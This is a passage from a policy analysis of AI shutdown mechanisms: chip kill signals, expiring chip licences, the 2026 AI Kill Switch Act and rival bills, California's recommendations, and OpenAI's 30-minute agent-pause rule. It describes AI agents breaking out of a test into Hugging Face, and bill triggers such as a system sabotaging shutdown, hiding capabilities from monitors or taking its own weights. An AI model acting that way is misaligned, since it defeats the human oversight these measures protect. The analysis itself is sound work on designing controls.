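Castro gives no estimate of the costs. On the rough figures above, the direct cost is about 1% of a chip's price if the engineering cost is spread over a million chips, which would add little to the price of computing. The objection about buyers' trust is much stronger. Castro points out that American officials worry that China could remotely disable connected cars on US roads or cranes in US ports, so they can hardly expect other countries to accept American control over their chips.

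If distrust cost a chipmaker one order of 100,000 chips, the company would lose $2.5 billion in revenue, nearly a year's rent on the 99,000 known chips. The loss might be much smaller while demand is strong, because the chipmaker could sell the same chips to another buyer. The loss would be larger if competitors could supply enough chips. CSIS suggests that firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit, because buyers may see their products as subject to fewer political constraints, whether or not they are technically better.

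Castro's argument about export controls is weaker as an objection to licences, because the United States might keep the controls with or without licences. The objection would then depend on whether licences lost more sales than they allowed.

### The industry's complaints about compliance

The industry's recent complaints are mostly about proposals to track where chips are, which would be a simpler requirement than licensing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called such requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* warn that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would give Chinese competitors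 more of the market.

Supporters doubt that the technology is so difficult. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. CAIS Action Fund says prototypes already work on H100 chips. It also objects to the trade associations' demand that companies validate the technology at global scale before the law requires it, since companies have little reason to deploy it that widely until then.

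These replies are reasonable for location checks but less convincing for licences, which have no public prototype and do more harm when they fail.

### Access to closed markets

Proponents think critics overlook that, for some buyers, the alternative to a licensed chip is no chip at all, because export rules forbid the sale. CNAS argued in a December 2024 paper that officials restrict exports so broadly because they can't tell who has a chip after it leaves the country. Broad rules burden harmless buyers and encourage foreign firms to remove American suppliers from their supply chains. CNAS and Castro both fear losing foreign customers, but disagree about whether blanket export controls or controls built into chips would drive more of them away.

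In its January 2024 report, CNAS proposed rewarding chipmakers with market access instead of public money. The Department of Commerce would promise, for example, to relax export controls for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to new countries, if firms built in specified security features. The idea comes from vaccines, which governments have promised to buy before they were developed.

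The Chinese market is large enough to make such a promise attractive. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors to expect no further revenue from China. At that rate, a year's sales would be 60 times the $160 million assumed for engineering. China might not want the chips, though, given its regulator's suspicions about the H20. Burga, who also favours trading access for security features, would not sell even secured chips to China or Russia, because a determined government might break the protection.

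Burga's plan concerns countries under partial restrictions. Under the January 2025 rules, a firm in one of these countries could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. The plan would have cut this limit to 200 for the less trusted countries in the group, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. Each buyer could then have imported up to 1,500 more chips a year without a licence if they had the features, adding up to $37.5 million in sales. The Trump administration later abandoned the system of country limits, so the plan would need new rules.

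Even then, chipmakers might not choose licences. Burga's draft would accept a reliable, tamper-resistant location check in place of a mechanism that throttles the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a software location check would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. If both options gave the same market access, a chipmaker would probably choose the location check because it is cheaper and less likely to frighten buyers.

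Proponents also accept some of the arguments against moving quickly. CNAS warns that rushed designs could force a sharp trade-off between security and usability, and Burga thinks that requiring every chip to include immature mechanisms could backfire by adding prohibitive costs or reducing performance.

Burga's main precedent is a 2016 rule that exempted well-encrypted data from normal export restrictions. All the major US cloud companies now offer and advertise storage that meets the standard. But encryption protects the customer's own data, while a licence lets somebody else stop the customer's chips. Buyers who can already get chips without a licence would have little reason to pay for one.

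## What current laws and products require

AI chips will probably carry expiring licences only if a law or a dominant seller insists on them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American politicians proposed several laws on shutting down AI systems. Four questions help to compare these proposals with each other and with the rules that companies have set for themselves:

1. Where does the measure act?
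2. What happens if no message arrives?
3. Who could block it?
4. How soon must the system stop?

### The levels at which a shutdown can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the hardware that runs an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control of the switch and may not be the system's developer. A network-level switch might block one internet address or cut the links between many, and an infrastructure-level switch might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

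The infrastructure level is better split into the chip and the facility around it, because an order to a facility depends on its operator, while a mechanism inside a chip can work against the operator's wishes. A shutdown can therefore act on the model, the network, the facility or the chip. Most of the 2026 proposals act on the model and leave the switch with the company that runs it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

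The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours. The example fleet's 99,000 known chips would supply that in two weeks, while the 1,000 diverted chips would need nearly four years. Whoever holds the diverted chips is therefore unlikely to train a covered system soon, but might run a copy of one. The bill would not apply to a smuggler without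 the required revenue.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running the trained model), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version could keep a hospital's service running during a shutdown. A chip-level stop doesn't allow this, because it halts the chip whatever model is running.

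The department could issue an emergency order after deciding that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
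- The system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the shutdown order, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. This is like a kill signal for chips, except that the company has to act on it. If the department never learns of the incident, or its officials can't agree that one has occurred, no order goes out and the system keeps running.

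A shutdown order may not work in some of the situations that trigger it. If an AI system has interfered with its shutdown mechanism, the department's remedy is to order the company to shut it down, perhaps with the same mechanism. A company that has lost control of the system can't comply, however large the fine. The government would then have to act on the network or the building, and would face the legal and physical difficulties of cutting the power.

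### How fast the House bill would work

The bill sets no deadline in hours for a shutdown. After receiving a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then check the confirmation through an audit, the system's records or an inspection. This check is sensible because the company's confirmation needs backing, just as a chip's signed reply needs backing from an inspector or an electricity meter.

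The department may take longer to learn of an incident than it takes to stop the system. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the department first heard of one on the last day, the 99,000 known chips could have run for 35.6 million chip-hours in those 15 days, enough to develop another system above the bill's $100 million threshold.

Under the bill, a company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the order would stand and a stopped system would stay stopped. The department's silence would have this effect only after someone had given an order. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

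The penalty for failing to keep a working shutdown ability would be up to $2 million a day, and for defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger sum is nearly three times the value of a day's use of the known chips, which is $7.1 million at $3 an hour. It might still be less than a company's revenue from its models, since a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from them takes in over $20 million a day. The department could impose a penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which takes time in an emergency.

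Another clause may weaken the penalties further. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could avoid a fine by repairing it within a month. The clause makes sense for defects found in routine tests, but the bill itself doesn't require such tests. The department might require them in its rules, which it would have to issue within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

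### The exemption for tests

None of the triggers applies to an incident during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Without this exemption, a developer who tested whether a model would resist shutdown might have to report an emergency if the model did resist.

The exemption may also cover the breach that drew attention to the bill, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The sponsors probably didn't draft it with that breach in mind, because the text is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything.

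The department could reply that agents inside another company's servers have left the controlled environment, so the red-teaming exemption no longer applies. That seems the better reading of "red-teaming", but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could rely on that phrase instead. It would be simpler to end the exemption as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

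Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI's agent combined the unreleased model with one of its GPT models. The department might therefore have had some claim over part of the agent, but that is a weak basis for an emergency power.

### A shutdown under existing law

The US government had already caused two AI models to go offline before Lieu introduced the bill. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the department acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month,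 Roll Call reports, and Anthropic restored the service.

This was a model-level stop carried out by a company that cooperated, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if an owner refused. It does show how a narrow order becomes a broad one when the company can't separate the people the order covers from everyone else. American users lost access although the government had no objection to them. The House bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that would help only if they also knew who held the accounts.

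### Rival bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model on sale in the United States. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* describes the aim as letting AI laboratories shut down agents "at a moment's notice". The developer would decide when to use the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), so a developer could choose not to use it.

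On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, arguing that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate never voted on the bill itself. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds largely address Paul's concern about small medical tools, though a doctor's software that relied on a large company's model would still stop working when that model was shut down.

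Representative Kean has introduced another House bill, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue an order before an incident, and the order could stop training as well as a product already on the market, but the work would continue until the secretary acted.

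The midterm elections changed the prospects of these bills more than their content. On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress takes over in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do that, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. President Trump, who dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation in September, is a larger obstacle.

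### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It did not require companies to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) makes clear, although many headlines linked it to one. According to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*, Newsom said the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", and that the experts would have to work out what it should mean. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

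Unlike the House bill, the order specified that an independent organisation would have to verify on an ongoing basis that the switch worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). This is valuable because an AI company could own a shutdown tool that nobody had ever used on a live model. The engineers who inspected Sydney's train pedals for years similarly confirmed only that a train could run. The order also asked for a definition of safety incidents that includes loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack", which would avoid the doubt about tests in the House bill.

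The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers of large systems show they can shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel would also cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the example fleet, the known chips could then do 4.8 million chip-hours of work before a report was due, down from 35.6 million.

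Under a California proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, before any court review, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. An inquiry would follow each order, which should help the state learn from mistaken shutdowns.

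California can't carry out these recommendations without new legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and a bill would probably reach Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. Congress could also limit what California can require. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting, and a 48-hour deadline looks like such an obligation. An outline that Trahan published on 19 November would instead keep state laws that give more protection, but no bill text had followed by 26 November.

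### Tracking chips without stopping them

The Chip Security Act, the bill that deals most directly with the hardware, would require location checks but no kill switch. If a chip stopped responding to these checks, it would keep working, but the seller or the government would have a reason to investigate.

For the example fleet, such checks could reveal that 1,000 chips had left their lawful buyers. The 600 chips in the shielded hall would report no location, and the bill provides no way to turn them off. The information would still help a licensing authority decide which chips to refuse, but a government with only the location checks would have to find the hall and send somebody there.

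Nvidia objects to kill switches but has its own location-tracking software, and in late November 2026 it introduced a tracking requirement for some foreign cloud providers. Because Nvidia has most of the market, it can impose such terms much faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can also withdraw them. Tracking is a weaker control for cloud providers than for other buyers, because a chip can stay in its approved location while a prohibited customer abroad rents it over the internet.

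### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has adopted a rule for its own agents that defaults to stopping. When an alarm goes off, responders must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the evidence is unclear or the responders disagree, the agent stops. This reverses the usual burden of proof in an emergency and addresses the problem of a system that keeps running while officials argue.

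It resembles a dead-man switch in that respect, but the default is part of a procedure and no chip enforces it. The 30 minutes start only when an alarm goes off, so an agent that hides its activity could run indefinitely, whereas a licence's time limit runs without an alarm. Somebody also has to carry out the pause, which might be impossible if responders had lost access to their own systems, as Facebook's engineers did in 2021. Software that paused the agent at the deadline unless a responder cleared the alarm would remove that second weakness, provided the agent couldn't alter the software.

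OpenAI's half-hour limit is short compared with chip licences. An agent using all 99,000 known chips could do 49,500 chip-hours of work in that time, compared with up to 2.4 million under a one-day licence. OpenAI can use the shorter limit because a cable failure doesn't trigger it and a mistaken pause affects one agent. Frequent false alarms would still be a danger, since tired responders might learn to clear them without looking, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press a key to continue past its error messages. OpenAI could also relax the rule without outside approval.

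### No requirement for a dead-man switch

None of these measures requires AI chips to have a dead-man switch or a chip-level kill signal. A company could meet the House bill's requirements with expiring licences, because the bill specifies what the company must be able to do but not how. The bill would not penalise a company whose systems kept running after losing contact, unless they also failed to stop when ordered.

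| Measure and status in late 2026 | Where it acts | If no message arrives | Who could block it | How soon the system must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** (in a House committee) | Model | The system keeps running | The company, or an AI system that controls the shutdown tools | No fixed time after an order |
| **AI Emergency Button Act** (stalled in the Senate) | Model | The system keeps running | The company, which would hold the switch | When the company decides |
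| **California's recommendations** (need legislation) | Model | The system keeps running | The company, an AI system that controls the shutdown tools, or a court | At once after an order |
| **Chip Security Act** (a bill) | Chip, for tracking only | The chip keeps running | The chip's owner could block the location check | Never |
| **Nvidia's tracking requirement** (company policy) | Chip, for tracking only | The chip keeps running | Whoever holds the chip could block the location check | Never |
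| **OpenAI's 30-minute rule** (company policy) | Model, through the agent | Responders pause the agent | Responders who wrongly clear the alarm, or an agent that raises none | Within 30 minutes of an alarm |

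## Combining a kill signal with an expiring licence

An authority could require both a kill signal and an expiring licence. The signal would shut chips down quickly, and the licence would stop chips that the signal can't reach. Petrie's 2025 design uses only the licence and Forzani's uses only the signal, but engineers already combine a stop command with a dead-man switch on some radio-controlled vehicles.

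### Destroying a rocket that loses its link

If a rocket heads for a town, a safety officer can end the flight with a kill signal sent by radio. The equipment on board, called a flight termination system, usually blows the vehicle apart or shuts down its engines. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share, requires the system to process an "arm" command before it will accept a "terminate" command, and to respond within 50 milliseconds of a completed command.

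Some vehicles also have a dead-man switch, which range engineers call a fail-safe. It works in four steps:

1. Just before or shortly after the vehicle starts to move, the launch team or an automatic signal turns the fail-safe on.
2. The receiver checks continuously for a tone or message from the ground.
3. If the tone or message disappears, a timer starts. It resets to zero if contact returns in time and, on some receivers, lasts at least ten milliseconds.
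4. If the timer runs out, the receiver arms and terminates the flight without a command.

The length of the timer depends on the vehicle's performance, presumably because a faster vehicle can reach people sooner.

Designers can link two receivers so that neither ends the flight unless both have lost contact. If each receiver independently lost contact by mistake on one flight in 100, both would do so on one in 10,000. The Range Commanders Council still expects some false terminations. It may accept them if the vehicle's operator accepts the risk to the mission, calculates how likely false terminations are, and shows that people and property are protected.

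The standard is good evidence that the two mechanisms can work together, but it doesn't include failure rates. A rocket flight also usually lasts minutes, while a chip's licences have to work for years. Launch teams can disable the fail-safe with a plug, a jumper or sometimes a radio command, and a similar override on a chip would help smugglers avoid a shutdown.

### What drones do when the control link fails

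On the same test ranges, a remotely piloted aircraft without an autopilot must fall within the area that the range has cleared of people if it loses its control link. An aircraft with an autopilot may stay stable after losing the link, but it also needs a termination system independent of the ordinary controls. The ordinary controls must be able to end the flight too, but they can't override the independent system.

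The Range Commanders Council allows crewed aircraft converted into targets to use a fail-safe that acts only when both the control link and the termination link are lost. It warns designers to look for faults that would keep the aircraft from detecting the loss. The equivalent fault in a chip would be a licence meter that never reaches zero.

Many consumer drones fly back to their take-off point when they lose contact. The closest equivalent for a chip is to save its work before the licence expires and then halt. Ordinary drones are less useful as a guide to what the law should require, because the US rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

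### Either mechanism can stop the chip

A designer first has to decide whether a stop order overrides a chip's valid licence. It should, as in rocketry, where a fail-safe must never interfere with a commanded termination.

| | Valid licence | Expired licence |
|---|---|---|
| **No stop order in force** | The chip runs | The chip stops |
| **Stop order in force** | The chip stops | The chip stops |

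A new licence should therefore not clear a stop order, because otherwise a renewal server with no record of the emergency could restart the chips the next morning. A "resume" order should also not extend a licence.

Requiring both an expired licence and a stop order before a chip stops would prevent many false stops. But the licence would then be useless for the 600 diverted chips in the shielded hall, which would never receive the order. If either mechanism alone can stop a chip, the chip is subject to false stops from both.

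### Keys and channels that fail separately

A second mechanism adds little protection if one fault can disable both. The Range Commanders Council requires each of a rocket's two termination circuits to have its own power source, cables and connectors, and wants designers to mount them apart so that one failure can't damage both. It also requires that no single software failure can disable both.

A firmware kill signal combined with Petrie's 2024 firmware licence would fail that test, because one stolen firmware-signing key or one flaw could disable both. Petrie's embedded licence would work better with a firmware kill signal. If the controller that receives both stop orders and licences froze, the chip would miss a stop order, but its security blocks would eventually halt it for lack of new licences.

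The authority should also use separate keys, because the three kinds of message need different safeguards. Suppose three offices each hold one key of each kind:

| Message | Offices that must sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | Any one of three | Speed matters most |
| **Resume** | Any two of three | One thief shouldn't be able to undo a stop |
| **Licence** | Any two of three | One theft or loss shouldn't decide whether the fleet runs |

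If each of the three offices' keys has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, as assumed earlier, the chance that a thief gets a working stop key is about 3% a year. That is a high risk to accept for a faster stop, but the other two offices can order the chips to resume and then replace the stolen key.

The authority should keep the list of chips whose licences it will renew on a different server from the one that sends stop orders. An intruder who controlled only one server could then block the stop order or keep signing licences, but not both.

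### Licence length by site

Adding a kill signal allows longer licences at sites the signal reaches, because the licence there has to stop chips quickly only when the signal fails. By the earlier formula, the longest outage each site is sure to keep running through is the licence length minus both the time between renewals and the delivery time.

| Site | Licence | Renewal | Delivery | Outage it always survives |
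|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data centre on the network** | 7 days | Daily | Seconds | 6 days |
| **Known site with no network** | 7 days | Every 3 days | 2 days by courier | 2 days |
| **Buyer in a country with much smuggling** | 1 day | Hourly | Seconds | 23 hours |

These licences are time-based, so the chip needs a secure clock. But the chip could safely reload the same licence after a power cut, which Petrie's designs don't allow.

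The authority can also use licences to keep the kill signal's route open. It could renew a chip's licence only if the chip had recently answered a status request over that route, so an owner who blocked the route would lose the licence within a week. The owner might let status requests through and block only stop orders. To prevent this, the authority could encrypt both and make them the same length, though the chip would have to store a secret key. An owner could still block everything once a dispute began, but the chips would then run for at most seven more days.

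### Renewal by satellite or courier

The size of the site mainly determines whether a satellite link or a courier is the better backup route for licences. With 10,000 security blocks per chip, each renewal sends 160 kilobytes out of the chip and brings 640 kilobytes back.

A hospital with 500 chips would send 80 megabytes and receive 320. Over a slow satellite link of one megabit per second, that would take about 53 minutes. A data centre with 33,000 chips would need almost two days just to receive its licences over the same link, so a courier with a drive might be faster. At 100 megabits per second, the data centre's download would take 28 minutes.

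A satellite link could also carry stop orders if the owner left it connected. Each site should renew its licence over its backup route about once a month, because an unused route may not work in a storm.

### Restarting after a false stop

If a licence expired by mistake, the chip needs only a new licence. If the authority sent a stop order by mistake, the chip needs a resume order, which should state the number of the stop order it cancels. If order 41 was a mistake and order 42 was genuine, a resume order for 41 would leave 42 in force, even if the messages arrived in the wrong sequence.

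Seven-day licences make it easier to recover from a mistaken stop order. If the authority withholds renewals while it investigates, a chip that renewed its licence that morning has more than six days left. If the authority finds the mistake within that time, the chip can restart as soon as the resume order arrives. After a longer investigation, all 99,000 known chips would need new licences at once, and servers built only for ordinary daily renewal would take about a day to sign them.

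### A fleet-wide stop from Monday to Monday

Suppose every chip in the example fleet has a seven-day licence that renews at 6 a.m. each day. As in the earlier examples, 400 of the diverted chips are online, 600 are in the shielded hall, and their holders have been obtaining licences under false pretences. At 1 p.m. on a Monday, the authority decides to stop every chip.

| Time | What happens | Chips that may still be running |
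|---|---|---|
| **Monday, 1:00 p.m.** | The authority stops all renewals and sends the stop order | 100,000 |
| **Monday, 1:05 p.m.** | 98,901 known chips reply that they have halted, and the 400 online diverted chips halt too | 699 |
| **Monday, 2:00 p.m.** | Repair records account for 90 of the 99 silent known chips | 609 |
| **Tuesday, 1:00 p.m.** | Inspectors find the other nine and disconnect them | 600 |
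| **Next Monday, 6:00 a.m.** | The last licences expire | 0 |

The authority doesn't need to know which chips are missing, because it refuses every renewal.

The fleet could do at most about 105,000 chip-hours of work after the decision, and the shielded hall would account for 96,600 of them. Other designs compare as follows:

| Design | Most work after the decision |
|---|---|
| **Kill signal alone** | 8,500 chip-hours, plus 14,400 a day in the shielded hall with no end |
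| **Seven-day licences alone** | 16.1 million chip-hours |
| **One-day licences alone** | 1.7 million chip-hours |
| **Kill signal and seven-day licences** | 105,000 chip-hours |
| **Kill signal and one-day licences** | 19,000 chip-hours |

Lawful owners lost 297,000 chip-hours to the cable cut in the first example because their licences had to be renewed daily. Seven-day licences would have avoided that loss, but they would give the diverted chips 86,000 more chip-hours, which is why one-day licences look better in the last row. Which length is better depends on what the holders of the diverted chips are doing with them.

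The timeline also assumes that the stop order reaches the chips. If the operator of the known data centres had cut the cable and kept inspectors out, the chips there could have run until the following Monday and done 15.9 million chip-hours of work. When a known owner refuses to comply, the chips stop only when the licence expires or the police intervene, whichever comes first.

### What the combination doesn't solve

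Stockpiled licences are harmless if they all expire on a set date and the chip's clock is reliable. If each licence instead allows a set amount of work, an owner can keep using the stockpile, and a kill signal would stop this only on the chips it reached.

A kill signal can't reach a shielded chip, so the owner only has to defeat the licence to keep the chip running. Adding a kill signal to an expiring licence therefore doesn't make tampering with shielded chips any harder.

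Petrie cites an estimate that the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips is doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had both mechanisms, older chips without them would provide half of the total after ten months and about 4% after four years. Their share would fall only because the total had grown, and they could do as much work as before until they wore out.

Neither a kill signal nor an expiring licence stops the chips if the server signs every renewal request and nobody orders a stop. Requiring officials to approve renewals each week would limit this risk. But with seven-day licences, the chips could keep running for up to 14 days after officials stopped acting, rather than eight.

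### Questions for judging a proposed design

1. What does the chip do when no message arrives, and after how long?
2. Does a stop order override a valid licence, and who can reverse it?
3. Could one stolen key, software flaw or broken part disable both mechanisms?
4. How long can a refused chip keep running, counting saved licences, approval lists and overrides?
5. How long an outage is each lawful site sure to survive, and when did it last use its backup route?
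6. How will the authority find out whether a silent chip has stopped?
7. How often may lawful chips stop by mistake, and how quickly can they restart?
8. How many chips in use lack the mechanism?
9. What happens if nobody at the authority does anything for a month?
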